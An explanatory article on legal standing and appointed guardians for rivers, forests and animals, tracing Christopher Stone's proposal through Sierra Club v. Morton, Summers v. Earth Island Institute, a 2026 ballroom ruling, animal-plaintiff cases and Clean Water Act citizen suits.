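# Legal standing and appointed guardians for rivers, forests and other natural entities

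## What standing is, and Christopher Stone's proposal to give it to nature

Legal standing for nature is the idea that a river, a forest or a species should be able to appear in court as a party in its own name, with a person to act for it. The best-known argument for it is *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), an article by the American law professor Christopher Stone. Ecuador wrote rights of nature into its constitution in 2008. New Zealand's parliament has since made a river and a mountain ecosystem legal persons, and Colombia's Constitutional Court has recognised the polluted Atrato River as a holder of rights. Takacs (2023) notes in *Standing for Rivers, Mountains—and Trees—in the Anthropocene* that by 2019 the UN Secretary-General was calling this the fastest-growing legal movement of the century.

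A natural entity is a river, lake, forest, species or ecosystem that the law treats as a single thing. A river cannot hire a lawyer, sign a settlement or say what it needs, so someone has to do these things for it, and someone else has to choose that person and check their work.

### Standing, legal persons, guardians and trustees

Standing is the right to have a court hear one's claim, whether or not the claim succeeds. The word does not appear in the United States Constitution, but American judges base the federal rule on Article III, which limits them to "cases" and "controversies". They use the rule to turn away people who have a grievance but no dispute of their own. Stone (2010), in the third edition of *Should Trees Have Standing?*, gives the example of a Senate that asks the federal courts whether a bill under debate is constitutional. The judges would have to decline because the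 bill has not yet harmed anyone and there is no wrongdoer. State courts follow their own rules, and some do hear abstract questions of this kind.

To have standing in a federal court, a plaintiff must show injury in fact, causation and redressability. Injury in fact is a concrete, personal harm that has already happened or is about to happen. Causation means that the harm is fairly traceable to something the defendant did or failed to do. Redressability means that a ruling for the plaintiff would probably repair or prevent the harm. An angler who fishes below a paper mill and finds the fish dead can probably show all three. Someone a thousand miles away who is appalled to read about it in the newspaper cannot show injury in fact. A court would apply these tests to the river itself only if the law treated it as a legal person.

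A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Companies, trusts, cities and nation-states all qualify, as do ships for some purposes. In an American case of 1844, pirates had seized a ship and used it without the owners' knowledge, and the government later condemned and sold it. The owners objected, but the Supreme Court ruled against them because the proceeding was against the ship, for the ship's own offence. Legal persons do not all have the same rights. A company can own land and sue, but it cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination.

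A guardian is someone whom a court or statute appoints to act for an entity, called the ward, that cannot act for itself. The guardian must serve the ward's interests. Some guardians, called guardians *ad litem*, serve for a single lawsuit, while others look after all of a ward's affairs for years. A trustee holds or manages property for the benefit of others and must answer for how it is used. Stone wanted one person to act as both guardian and trustee for a river, speaking for it in court and managing its money.

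### Three tests for holding a right

Stone had the idea in 1971 while teaching an introductory course on property. Near the end of one class, he saw that the students were losing interest and asked them to imagine a legal system in which rivers, lakes and trees had rights. This caused an uproar, and by his own account he wrote the article to find out whether he had said something incoherent. He telephoned the library to ask for a pending case in which such rights would change the result, and within half an hour the librarians found a dispute over the Mineral King valley in California. When the Supreme Court ruled on that case in 1972, Justice William O. Douglas took up Stone's argument in a dissent.

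Stone argues that a thing has a legal right only if some public authority is willing to review what others do to it. For example, an expelled student has no right to an education if no judge or official will make the university give its reasons or hold a hearing. Stone sets three further tests for being a *holder* of rights. The thing must be able to start legal proceedings at its own behest, the court must consider injury to the thing itself when deciding whether to grant relief, and the relief must benefit the thing itself.

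Stone illustrates the tests with two imaginary societies that both permit slavery. In one, the master of a beaten slave can sue the attacker and recover the loss in the slave's market value. In the other, the slave can sue, the court measures the damages by the slave's own pain and suffering, and the slave keeps the money. Both societies discourage beatings, but only the slave in the second holds rights. By this measure, a stream at common law (law made by judges case by case rather than by statute) was in the position of the slave whose master sues.

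The rights Stone proposes are more limited than the word may suggest. He calls it silly to think they would forbid anyone from cutting down a tree. He points out that people have rights too, yet American states could still execute them when he was writing.

### The polluted stream

Under the common law, ordinarily only a riparian, an owner of land along the bank, could challenge a polluter upstream. Riparians have many reasons not to sue. They may pollute the river themselves, or depend on the factory doing the damage for their living. In 1895 California's attorney general asked a court to stop pollution by the Elk River Mill and Lumber Company. The court refused because the owners downstream, most of whom depended on the mill's business, had not complained. Even owners who object may find their own losses too small to justify a lawsuit. If a hundred owners each lose $100 a year, a polluter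 can do $10,000 of harm every year without being sued.

When somebody does sue, the judge weighs the polluter's costs of stopping against the owner's costs of putting up with the pollution, but does not count the harm to fish and turtles. In 1886 Pennsylvania's highest court let a coal company go on discharging mine water into a tributary of the Lackawanna River. The court held that the plaintiff's "mere private personal inconveniences" had to give way to a great public industry.

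In Stone's best-known numerical example, a factory does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream, but the downstream owners who sue can prove only $3,000 of loss to themselves. If stopping would cost the factory more than $3,000 a year, it saves money by paying the owners and continuing to pollute. The owners don't have to spend any of the $3,000 on restocking or dredging the stream.

To extend the example, suppose treating the waste would cost $6,000 a year and prevent $10,000 of damage. The factory's managers would still choose to pay the $3,000. If they owed the full $10,000, they would build the treatment plant.

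An injunction, a court order to stop polluting, does not solve the problem, because the owners can sell their right to enforce it. They will accept any sum above their $3,000 loss, and the factory will offer any sum below the cost of its next best option, which is treatment at $6,000. Nobody represents the stream in that bargain. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, seems to have expected such a bargain in 1927, when he granted an injunction against pollution and suggested that the defendant "make its peace with the plaintiff as best it can".

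### How a guardian would work

Stone's solution comes from the law on people who can no longer manage their own affairs. He argues that a river's inability to speak is no reason to deny it standing, because companies, infants and universities cannot speak in court either, and lawyers speak for them.

The procedure starts when a "friend" of the river, someone who believes it is in danger, applies to a local court to become its guardian. Stone thought existing statutes might already allow this. California's law defined an incompetent person as one who could not manage his property unaided because of old age, disease, weakness of mind "or other cause", and Stone imagined bold lawyers arguing that the last phrase covered a river. Equally bold lawyers had persuaded the Supreme Court that a railroad company was a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment, which most people had thought of as a protection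 for freed slaves. If the argument failed, legislators could pass a special statute, which might cover natural objects on private as well as public land, perhaps with slightly different standards.

Once appointed, the guardian could inspect the river and report on its condition to the court. If the law offered any redress, the guardian would sue in the river's name, without having to show that the pollution had hurt a club's members. Between lawsuits, the guardian would test what factories discharge, monitor the officials who also test it, and represent the river when agencies set water quality standards. Stone compares this role to that of the trustee a court appoints to run a bankrupt company. Someone who looks after a ward for years learns about problems beyond the one in dispute.

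A court could remove a guardian for a conflict of interest or for other reasons, appoint a replacement, or end the guardianship altogether. Stone admits in a footnote that supervision would be difficult, since a river has no human beneficiaries with a selfish reason to watch the guardian. He suggests giving the task to the state attorney general, who already oversees charitable trusts. The choice is awkward because a few pages later he describes attorneys general as political creatures with too many other duties to be relied on to protect nature.

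If the guardian sues and loses, the judgment binds the river. Stone considers this an advantage because some judges feared that a Committee to Preserve our Trees could lose its case, reorganise under another name and sue again over the same trees. A single official guardian would prevent this, although a court might let other groups join the case. But if a lazy or incompetent guardian loses the lawsuit, the river loses its claim, and Stone gives no rule for choosing between rival applicants for guardianship.

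Stone expected no shortage of guardians. He named American conservation groups such as the Sierra Club, the Environmental Defense Fund and Friends of the Earth, which had lawyers and technical experts to call on. As Takacs observes, he did not think of indigenous peoples, who had long acted as guardians of such places. Some later laws have given them a formal voice. By 2010 Stone had come to prefer guardians and trustees whom a statute names in advance. He also liked a German arrangement under which the government approves certain non-profit associations to take part in planning decisions and to litigate. He recognized that an administration hostile to environmental protection could appoint unsympathetic or inept people as official trustees.

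### Two objections

Stone expected critics to object that nobody can judge what a river or a forest needs. He replied that people make decisions for others every day, often on weaker evidence. He could tell that his lawn needed water from its dry blades, bald spots and yellowing, but he argued that the Attorney General has no comparable signs that "the United States" wants to appeal against a judgment. Similarly, the guardian of a stand of pines in a smog-ridden district could say with more confidence that the pines want the smog stopped than company directors can say that "the corporation" wants to pay a dividend.

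The pines are a good example, because smog is bad for a pine on nearly any account of its welfare. The lawn is a weaker one. Somebody laid it and wants it green, so the standard by which it "needs" water is partly the owner's. Rivers are harder still, because a river that engineers have dammed or warmed may keep flowing with different species in it, and somebody then has to decide which state of the river is the right one. Stone wrote in 2010 that "Humans prefer, not rivers," which conceded much of this point.

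The other objection is that nature already has guardians in government departments. Stone answers that the Department of the Interior looks after only federal public lands and has to balance several goals and satisfy many interest groups, including environmentalists. Local bodies could be worse, and he cites a 1969 *Los Angeles Times* editorial complaining that the law reserved five of the seven seats on California's regional water quality boards for spokesmen for industrial, governmental, agricultural or utility users. Attorneys general had limited powers over pollution, and they had to consider the tax base and voters who worried about street crime.

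These complaints rest on a more general argument, which does not depend on officials being corrupt or idle. Stone had no reason to doubt that officials ran the Social Security system for his benefit, yet he would not have given up his right to challenge their decisions about him. He wanted the national forests to be able to challenge decisions too, through an independent lawyer. The guardian would be an additional safeguard and would leave officials' powers unchanged.

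### Where one ward ends and another begins

A guardian needs a ward, and three of Stone's footnotes deal with the difficulty of saying where a ward stops. Sometimes the sensible unit is the stretch of river inside one jurisdiction, sometimes the whole river, sometimes the entire water cycle or nature as a whole. Lawyers have faced such choices before, he remarks. Some societies held a whole clan responsible for one member's crime, and others only the offending hand. (The same footnote mentions computers among the things that might one day hold rights.)

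He then describes how the choice could cause trouble. A county court appoints a guardian for a stream, and the guardian sues some polluters and loses. A federal court then appoints a guardian for the larger river system that includes the stream, and this second guardian sues the same polluters. If that case fails too, an international court might appoint a guardian for the whole water cycle, who would sue a third time. Because each plaintiff is technically new, the rule that a lost case binds the river would do little to protect the polluters from repeated suits.

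Stone believed that courts could manage the scheme. They could hold hearings before trial, allow other guardians to join the case, and exclude some natural objects from the scheme. Where several wards overlapped, the case could move to the court of the guardian whose ward was the most encompassing of those under acute threat. A later suit for a larger ward might sometimes be proper if its guardian had not delayed unreasonably. Stone thought all this no more complex than the problems that class actions had raised for years.

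But the larger the ward, the less sure anyone can be of its needs. It is easy to say that the pines need the smog to stop. It is harder to say that the pines' survival matters to the mountain, and harder still to say that it matters to the planet or the cosmos. Stone makes this point himself in a separate footnote, but it is hard to reconcile with his procedure, because moving a case to the guardian of the larger ward gives it to the person who can be least sure what their ward needs.

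In 2010 Stone returned to the problem, using the example of a stand of trees that beetles attack because winters have become too mild to kill the beetles. He asked whether a judge who appoints a spokesman for the trees must also hear one for the beetles, and whether the ward is a single tree, the stand, the species, or the ecosystem, which presumably includes the beetles. He also asked what should happen if keepers can save the rhinoceros as a species only by confining individual rhinoceroses in zoos. Stone did not think that judges could settle such questions unaided. He concluded that legislatures and agencies should decide which entities get protection and which of them take priority.

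### Pricing the damage

If the guardian wins, the court has to put a figure on the harm. Stone starts with human losses that nobody sues over. When a mill pollutes a lake, it harms the owners of motels and summer homes, bait sellers, and people who rent out rowboats, but each loss is too small or too remote from the mill to support a lawsuit. The lake's guardian could combine these losses into one claim and present the total as provisional evidence of the damage to the lake. Stone expected economists to accept this much, since it only makes the mill bear costs it was already imposing on others.

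Under Stone's proposal, the guardian would also claim for the death of eagles, the suffering of sea lions and the loss of species that have no commercial use. These losses have no market price, but a novel would have little or no price either if everyone were free to copy it. Copyright law gives the novel a price by making copyists pay. Stone proposes to do the same for eagles and wilderness by making those who harm them pay.

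Stone preferred to base damages on the cost of repair. A careless driver pays the victim's medical bills, and a polluter would likewise pay for dredging the river and restocking it with fish. He assumed that an estimate of $1 billion for saving Lake Erie was based on costs like these.

Stone acknowledges that repair can cost more than most people would think reasonable. In his example, a nuclear power station on the coast saves a million homes $1 a year each, but it warms the sea slightly, which threatens a rare species of sea urchin. Cooling the water would use up the entire saving. Stone does not insist that society pay for this. The operator might instead establish a colony of the urchins elsewhere or make some comparable contribution. Failing that, the court would have to estimate the loss, as courts do with pain and suffering, where nobody supposes that there is a correct figure. He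 would have judges lean towards high estimates, because people have so often learned too late that they had done more harm than they knew. He admits that such an estimate reflects what a society has decided to value. The amount claimed for the urchins would therefore depend far more on who estimated it than would a claim for dredging, which a guardian could support with invoices.

### The trust fund and other remedies

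Under Stone's proposal, if a judge declines to stop a polluter who does $50,000 of damage a year to a lake, both the owners and the lake would receive damages. The lake's share would go into a trust fund managed by its guardian. Fines for water pollution could also go into the fund instead of to the treasury. The guardian would use the money to keep the lake as close as possible to its condition when it acquired rights, or save the money until someone had worked out how to repair the damage. The lake would also be a party to any settlement over an injunction, so the owners could no longer trade away its interests. Guardians would draw their own fees and their lawyers' fees from the same fund, which gives them a personal interest in winning money and is another reason to supervise them.

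Rivers also drown people and ruin crops, and Stone suggests in passing that the fund could pay judgments against the river. This raises the boundary problem again, because it is unclear whether the river, the mountains or the snow is responsible when the Nile floods. In 2010, he judged that funds for environmental repair had become the most common of the three elements in his proposal.

Stone also proposed remedies that would apply before any damage was done. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies had to publish the likely environmental effects of major projects, along with the alternatives. Stone would have placed the same duty on private companies whose actions might do serious harm, and the findings would have gone to the board of directors so that junior managers could not hide them. A guardian could ask a court to halt a company that skipped the procedure. Stone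 also proposed nearly absolute protection for a few natural objects. The constitution would list these "preferred objects", and every branch of government would have to treat them with the greatest care.

Stone concedes that much of this could be done without any talk of rights. A legislature could allow more people to sue over river pollution and instruct judges to weigh the harm to the river. He thought the word "rights" would still make a difference. Judges have wide discretion over who must prove what in an environmental trial, and he suspected that judges who were used to speaking of a river's rights would use that discretion in the river's favour more often. This was a guess, and in 1972 there was almost no experience to test it against.

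American judges had begun to hear cases from conservation groups that could show no economic loss of their own. Stone argued that guardians would still be useful, because those rulings rested on the wording of particular federal statutes and covered only the acts of federal agencies. The rulings could not be used to protect a river that a private company was polluting on private land.

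## Mineral King and the human visitors who stand in for nature

Mineral King, the valley in the lawsuit that Stone's librarians found for him, is in the southern Sierra Nevada of California. In 1926 it became part of the Sequoia National Forest and Congress made it a game refuge. When the Forest Service approved a large ski resort there, the Sierra Club sued. The Supreme Court's 1972 ruling still shapes who can sue in US federal court over a natural place. The Court would not hear a claim based only on harm to the valley, but it would hear one from people whose own enjoyment of the valley would suffer.

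### The resort and the Sierra Club's gamble

The Forest Service had been considering Mineral King for recreation since the late 1940s. In 1965 it invited developers to bid for a resort costing at least $3 million, with beds for at least 100 people, and Walt Disney's company won. The final plan, as the U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), would have cost $35 million and brought in 14,000 visitors a day. Disney would have built motels, restaurants, swimming pools and car parks on 80 acres of the valley floor, and ski lifts on the slopes. California would have built a 20-mile access road, part of it through Sequoia National Park.

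The Sierra Club sued in June 1969, arguing that officials had broken several federal laws, including one that capped resort permits at 80 acres. To stay within the cap, the Forest Service had planned one permit for 80 acres and a second, revocable permit for the rest. A district judge found the Club's claims serious enough for a preliminary injunction, which stops a project until trial. The government appealed and won, partly because the Club had not shown that the resort would affect any of its members.

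The Club could easily have shown this. The Wilderness Society told the Supreme Court that the Club ran regular camping trips to Mineral King, but the Club had deliberately left them out of its complaint. McKeown's *The Trees Are Still Standing* reconstructs the decision from court files, the justices' papers and an interview with the Club's lawyer, Leland Selna. Before granting an injunction, a judge compares the harm to each side. The Club feared that any injury to its members would look small beside Disney's losses but thought the ruin of a valley would not, so it pleaded only harm to the valley. Selna told McKeown that the Club knew the risk and wanted to take it.

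In its brief to the Supreme Court, the Club complained of a "heads I win, tails you lose" trap. The judges would dismiss its case if it claimed no private injury, but if it did claim one, they would hear the case and then rule that a private injury could not outweigh the resort's public benefits. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, disagreed. He said plaintiffs needed a personal injury only to get into court, and once there they could argue for the public interest as well. If Stewart was right, the Club could have claimed a private injury without weakening its case, and had risked dismissal unnecessarily.

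### The ruling

The Court ruled against the Club by four votes to three in April 1972, with two recently appointed justices taking no part. The Club had relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people ask a court to review a federal agency's action if it has "adversely affected or aggrieved" them. Stewart accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife could count as an injury, even when many people shared it. This helped conservation groups, whose members seldom lose money when a forest is cut down. But he also required the plaintiff to be "among the injured", and the Club had not claimed that it was.

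If a long and expert interest in nature entitled the Sierra Club to sue, Stewart saw no objective ground for turning away a smaller or newer group, or any individual who cared just as much. He preferred to leave the decision to sue to people with a direct stake in the outcome.

The residents of Mineral King had the most direct stake, but Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in a dissent that they were unlikely to sue, because the resort would at first bring them work as guides and handymen. The owners downstream of the Elk River mill had kept quiet for much the same reason. Stewart's rule is more generous than the one in the Elk River case because it allows suits by visitors, such as a camper from San Francisco, as well as by residents, but it still leaves a place without a plaintiff if nobody goes there.

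### Douglas's dissent

Justice William O. Douglas wanted a federal rule that let people sue in the name of an "inanimate object" about to be damaged by roads and bulldozers. The valley itself could then have been the plaintiff, and he thought the case would be better titled *Mineral King v. Morton*.

Douglas knew of Stone's argument before it was in print. He had agreed to write a preface for the journal that was about to publish the article, and one of his law clerks was a friend and former protégé of Stone. McKeown thinks the clerk probably passed him a summary before the hearing. Douglas then wrote his first draft in about two hours. He also had ties to the plaintiff, the Sierra Club. He had sat on its board in 1961 and 1962 and gave up his life membership only in December 1970, a month after the Club asked the Court to take the case. He told the Club he had no particular case in mind,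 which McKeown finds hard to believe.

Douglas argued in his dissent that rivers, beaches and groves of trees should be treated like the ships, offices and companies that could already appear in court under their own names. Judges had allowed a salvage claim in the name of the rescuing ship, and had let a ship bring a counterclaim after a collision. English law had long recognised the "corporation sole", a legal person consisting of an office, such as a priest's or a king's, whose rights pass to the next holder. Ordinary companies also sued routinely.

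These precedents show that something without a mind can be a party to a lawsuit, but they are less helpful on who instructs its lawyer. A ship has an owner, a corporation sole has its priest, and a company has directors elected by shareholders. The nearest equivalent at Mineral King was the Forest Service, which had approved the resort.

Douglas therefore had to explain why the Forest Service should not speak for the forest. He thought that powerful interests controlled federal agencies through advisory committees, friendly working relations and the sympathy between regulators and the people they regulate, though he did not accuse the agencies of corruption. The government was spending about $75 million a year on some 1,500 advisory committees, made up almost entirely of industry representatives. The yearly timber cut in the national forests had risen from 5.6 billion board feet in 1950 to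 13.74 billion in 1971. Most of this evidence concerns logging, and Mineral King was a dispute about a ski resort, but Douglas also noted that the Forest Service's income from the resort would depend on Disney's profits. The government's lawyer had told the justices that Congress could stop the development whenever it liked. Douglas thought this was true only in theory, because Congress was too remote and too slow.

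Douglas proposed that people who know a place, rather than officials, should speak for it. He considered those who hike, fish, hunt or camp in a valley, or merely sit there in solitude, its "legitimate spokesmen", however few they are or far away they live. For a river, his examples were a fisherman, a canoeist, a zoologist and a logger. He accepted that people who had only read about the place in the news and rushed to defend it might be treated differently.

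The canoeist and the logger could easily end up on opposite sides. Suppose the Forest Service plans to thin the trees along a river. A canoeist who has paddled the river for twenty years sues in its name to stop the thinning. A logger who has worked its banks for just as long also asks to represent it, arguing that thinning will prevent a fire that would fill the water with ash. Both have the "meaningful relation" to the river that Douglas asks for, and he gives no rule for choosing between them. He might have answered that a judge should hear both, since his stated aim was only that someone be heard before the place was lost. But if one wants to accept a settlement on the river's behalf and the other wants to reject it, one of them has to have the authority to decide.

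A footnote in the dissent compares such a spokesman to the guardians *ad litem* whom judges already appoint. The judge would then choose the spokesman, though Douglas does not say on what grounds. Douglas adopted Stone's idea of the river as plaintiff but left out most of the arrangements for supervising, paying and replacing guardians. He also treated knowledge of a place as if it guaranteed loyalty to it. A hunter may know a valley's deer better than anyone and still want fewer of them, or more than the valley can feed.

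Blackmun's chambers doubted that Douglas's dissent would change much. Stern (2019), in *Standing for Everyone*, quotes a memorandum from Blackmun's papers that calls it "just an imaginative and novel method of arriving at Stewart's result". In most cases this is probably right, because a camper who could speak for the valley under Douglas's test could also sue over a spoiled camping trip under Stewart's. The tests give different results for people who know a place well but cannot say when they will next be there. Douglas would accept them as spokesmen because of their past visits, while Stewart would require them to show how the project would affect them.

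### Blackmun's alternatives and the fate of the valley

Blackmun offered the Court two other ways to hear the case. It could reinstate the injunction on condition that the Club immediately amend its complaint to mention its members' injuries. Or it could let an organisation with a sincere and established record in environmental work bring environmental cases, apparently without any injury. Justice William Brennan agreed with the second option, and Stern considers it more radical than anything in Douglas's dissent.

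Blackmun also calculated that if 14,000 visitors a day came four to a car over twelve hours, a car would pass any point on the two-lane mountain road every six seconds, counting return trips. He predicted that opposition would now fade and that Disney would rush to finish the resort.

This did not happen. About a week before the Court released its decision, Stewart added a note that the Club remained free to ask the district court for permission to amend its complaint. The Club did so, describing the injury to its members and adding a claim under the new National Environmental Policy Act. The Forest Service's study of the resort's environmental effects ran to almost 600 pages and was not ready until 1978. By then, McKeown writes, Disney had given up, and the parties had agreed in 1977 to end the lawsuit. Congress added Mineral King to Sequoia National Park in 1978.

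No court gave a final ruling on whether the permits were lawful. Delay, years of protest that damaged Disney's reputation, and an act of Congress kept the valley from being developed. The lawsuit contributed to the delay, and the Club could revive the suit because some members liked to camp in the valley.

### Visitors under oath

Conservation groups learned from this to plead what the Sierra Club had left out. An organisation can sue if at least one of its members could have sued alone, so before filing a case its lawyers look for a member who uses the site. The member swears a written statement, called an affidavit, that names the place, describes past visits, gives definite plans for another and explains how the project would spoil it. Once a judge accepts the affidavit, the group can argue about the forest as a whole. The member does not have to know much about forests, and nobody asks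 whether the other members chose them.

Ara Marderosian's affidavit shows what is enough for standing. In 2002 a fire burned part of the Sequoia National Forest, the same forest as Mineral King, and the Forest Service decided to sell the damaged timber on 238 acres at a site called Burnt Ridge. Marderosian had visited Burnt Ridge repeatedly and planned to return soon. He stated that the sale would harm his interest in viewing the plants and animals there. The government conceded that he had standing.

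The part of the groups' case that went beyond Burnt Ridge failed. A 1992 statute required the Forest Service to give the public notice of its projects, a chance to comment and a way to appeal. The Service had exempted timber sales of 250 acres or less after fires and similar damage, and five environmental groups argued that the exemption was illegal everywhere. A district judge agreed and blocked it nationwide, and an appeals court upheld the order. By then the parties had settled their dispute over Burnt Ridge. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the settlement had also resolved Marderosian's injury, so the groups needed another visitor to establish standing.

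The plaintiffs relied on Jim Bensman, who had been to 70 national forests, some of them hundreds of times, and had commented on perhaps a thousand Forest Service projects. He planned to visit more forests but named no sites except a series of projects in Pennsylvania's Allegheny National Forest, which he had often visited. Even for those, he said only that he wanted to go there. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the national forests cover more than 190 million acres, an area larger than Texas, and that Bensman was unlikely to come across a parcel the Service was about to log under the exemption. His wish to return to the Allegheny some day was too vague to give him standing. Douglas would surely have accepted Bensman as a spokesman for that forest.

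Justice Stephen Breyer answered in dissent that the government expected to carry out thousands of exempt projects. He wrote that one can be virtually certain snow will fall in New England this winter without knowing which towns will get it. The Sierra Club, one of the plaintiffs, had more than 700,000 members, and Breyer found it hard to believe that none of them would come across a single logged parcel. Scalia replied that judges do not work from statistical probabilities, and that if so many members were going to suffer, the groups should have been able to name one easily. The groups did name specific sites and visitors in later affidavits, but they filed them after the district judge had given judgment, and the majority refused to consider them.

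The Supreme Court held that nobody before it had standing to challenge the exemption, and did not decide whether the exemption was lawful. It overturned the nationwide order, and the exemption stayed in force. A group could still challenge one sale at a time if it heard of the sale early enough and had a member who visited the site. Groups may be unable to meet these conditions for a small burned parcel that few people visit, and the exemption made this harder by removing the required notices from which members could have learned of a sale. Scalia also wrote that harm to a forest, without harm to a visitor, would not support a lawsuit, and that Congress cannot remove the injury requirement by statute.

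### The White House ballroom

Until 2026, lawyers generally assumed that a regular visitor who lost a view had standing to sue. Scalia himself wrote in 2009 that harm to a plaintiff's "mere esthetic interests" was enough. A dispute about a building has put that assumption in doubt.

In October 2025 the federal government began replacing the East Wing of the White House with an underground military installation and a ballroom above it. CP24's *What a Nile crocodile case means for Trump’s DC building projects* (2026) puts the cost of the ballroom at $400 million. The National Trust for Historic Preservation sued, basing its standing on harm to a member, as such groups usually do. The member, architectural historian Alison Hoagland, said that she expected to be near the White House about once a month and that the ballroom's size would injure her aesthetic, cultural and historical interests.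 A district judge stopped most of the above-ground work, and an appeals court upheld the order.

On August 31, 2026, five U.S. Supreme Court justices suspended the judge's order in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation*. They concluded that the Trust probably lacked standing, because "mere offense, disagreement, or distaste" is not a concrete and personal injury. They reasoned that almost every government project offends somebody, so a looser rule would let nearly anyone challenge nearly anything. They added that Hoagland's expertise made no difference, quoting Stewart's refusal to let the Sierra Club sue based on its "special interest".

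Chief Justice John Roberts and the three liberal justices dissented. Roberts thought the ballroom was likely illegal because Congress had not expressly authorised it, as the law requires for buildings on federal parkland in Washington. On standing, he argued that Hoagland's objection went beyond disapproval, because she regularly went to look at a particular building and the project would change what she saw. In a leading 1992 case, the Court had accepted that wanting to observe an animal, even for purely aesthetic reasons, can support standing. Roberts wrote that under the new ruling, a wish to look at a crocodile could be enough but a wish to look at the White House could not.

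The majority ruled on an emergency application before deciding whether to take the case. At that stage the justices estimate who is likely to win, and the majority said it was not deciding whether the project was legal. The order lasts until the Court declines the case or decides it. Lower courts will still read the opinion for signs of the majority's views. Molly Roberts (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Ballroom Non-Decision* that the ruling left the law on aesthetic injury less clear.

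Whether visitors can still sue to protect natural places depends largely on how judges read the majority's treatment of earlier environmental cases. The five justices did not overrule any of those cases, but they described the successful plaintiffs as people who had lost more than a view, such as those whom pollution had driven from a river where they used to fish, camp and swim. They called Marderosian's interest in Burnt Ridge "recreational", although his affidavit was about viewing plants and animals, and they stressed that the government had conceded the point. Someone who swims in a river or camps in a valley should therefore still be able to sue. It is less clear whether someone who only looks can sue, such as a hiker who drives to an overlook each summer to see a forest that the government plans to clear.

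The legal scholar Michael Dorf suspects that a majority of the Court means to require plaintiffs to do more than look. In Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict*, he argues that it makes little sense to let only people who use nature enforce conservation laws, since those laws often exist to protect nature from human use. Someone with firm plans to approach polar bears in Alaska could sue to protect them, even though the trip would disturb the bears and endanger the visitor, while someone who cares deeply about the bears but leaves them alone could not. The second half of Dorf's title calls environmental standing "impossible" after the ballroom case, which goes further than the opinion does. But his objection to how people must qualify for standing is a good one, and it applied just as well before 2026.

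Another part of the ruling comes close to the trap that the Sierra Club's lawyers feared in 1969 if they pleaded their members' injuries. Before suspending the order, the majority weighed the government's evidence about national security and construction problems against only the offence that one member of the Trust would feel at the sight of the ballroom. The two rulings do not strictly conflict, because Stewart's assurance that plaintiffs could also argue for the public interest applied to plaintiffs who had standing, and the majority thought the Trust probably had none. A group defending a forest would still be wise to give the judge evidence of the damage to the forest along with its member's affidavit.

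### Animals and a river as named plaintiffs

Some lawyers have followed Douglas more literally and named the natural entity as a plaintiff. Not long after his dissent, lawyers in New York sued in the name of the Byram River over pollution. They also named a person directly affected by the pollution as a plaintiff, so no judge had to decide whether the river could sue.

The palila, an endangered honeycreeper that lives on the slopes of Mauna Kea in Hawaii, got further in court. The state allowed feral sheep and goats to roam land that the federal government had designated in 1978 as critical for the bird's survival. The U.S. district court's opinion in *Palila v. Hawaii Dept. of Land & Natural Resources* (1979) opens with the palila seeking the court's protection from these animals. The Sierra Club, two Audubon societies and Alan Ziegler had sued both for themselves and as the bird's "next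 friends", meaning people who sue for someone unable to do so.

The bird's side won, and according to the Hawai‘i Department of Land and Natural Resources' *Legal History*, the judge ordered the department to permanently remove all feral sheep and goats from the critical habitat. A second round of litigation concerned mouflon, wild sheep that the state had introduced for hunters and that fed on the trees the palila needed. ELR's *Palila v. Hawaii Dep't of Land & Natural Resources* (1988) reports the ruling on appeal that introducing the mouflon had harmed the bird in violation of the Endangered Species Act. The appeal judges added that the palila "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right" and that its name had earned a capital letter. At least two district courts later relied on this remark to hold that an animal could sue under the Act, one in a case about the marbled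 murrelet, a seabird, and the other in a case about the loggerhead turtle.

In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), the Ninth Circuit took back its earlier remark about the palila. The only plaintiff was the Cetacean Community, a lawyer's name for all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins. The lawyer wanted to stop the US Navy from using a powerful low-frequency sonar in wartime or under heightened threat until the government had reviewed its effects. The judges accepted that loud underwater noise can damage marine mammals' hearing and tissues. They called the court's earlier lines about the palila "rhetorical flourishes". Nobody in the palila case had disputed that most of the human plaintiffs could sue, so the court had never needed to decide whether the bird could.

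The judges saw nothing in the Constitution to prevent Congress from authorising a lawsuit in an animal's name, since companies, ships and infants already sue through other people, and they cited Stone on this point. But Congress had not done so. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue, and it defines a person to include individuals, companies and government bodies but not animals. As a fallback, the lawyer argued that the whales formed an association. The judges found no evidence of a formal one, and no sign that Congress had meant the word to cover a species.

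If Congress did pass such a law, the animals would probably meet the injury requirement more easily than Bensman did, because a whale with damaged hearing has suffered a concrete harm of its own. Congress would still have to decide who could hire the whale's lawyer. The Ninth Circuit described the Cetacean Community's lawyer as "self-appointed", and no one was responsible for checking whether he was the right person to speak for every whale. Meanwhile, a human organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued over the Navy's routine peacetime use of the same sonar and won a permanent injunction restricting the sonar in waters especially rich in marine life.

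## Citizen suits under American environmental statutes

A citizen suit is a case in which a private person enforces a public statute that allows such suits. The Endangered Species Act and many of the pollution laws that Congress passed in the 1970s allow them, although the Endangered Species Act does not let whales sue the Navy. Stone had complained that the early conservation rulings covered only the acts of federal agencies, but people can also bring citizen suits against private companies.

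### How a suit proceeds

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which limits the amount of each pollutant. If a tannery exceeds its chromium limit month after month, the U.S. Code's *Citizen suits* section lets "any citizen" sue it in federal court. The section defines a citizen as a person with an interest that "is or may be adversely affected", which is close to the wording the Supreme Court interpreted in the Mineral King case six months before the Act passed.

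The plaintiff must first write to the tannery, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the Act, and then wait 60 days. *An Analysis of Citizen Suit Provisions in Federal Environmental Law* (Agu, Covington and colleagues, 2025) explains that the delay gives the tannery time to comply and officials time to bring their own case. If the EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" the tannery in court, the citizen cannot file a separate suit but has a right to join a government case in federal court. The violations must also be continuing or likely to recur, so a tannery that permanently fixes its treatment plant before the 60 days are up will usually avoid a citizen suit.

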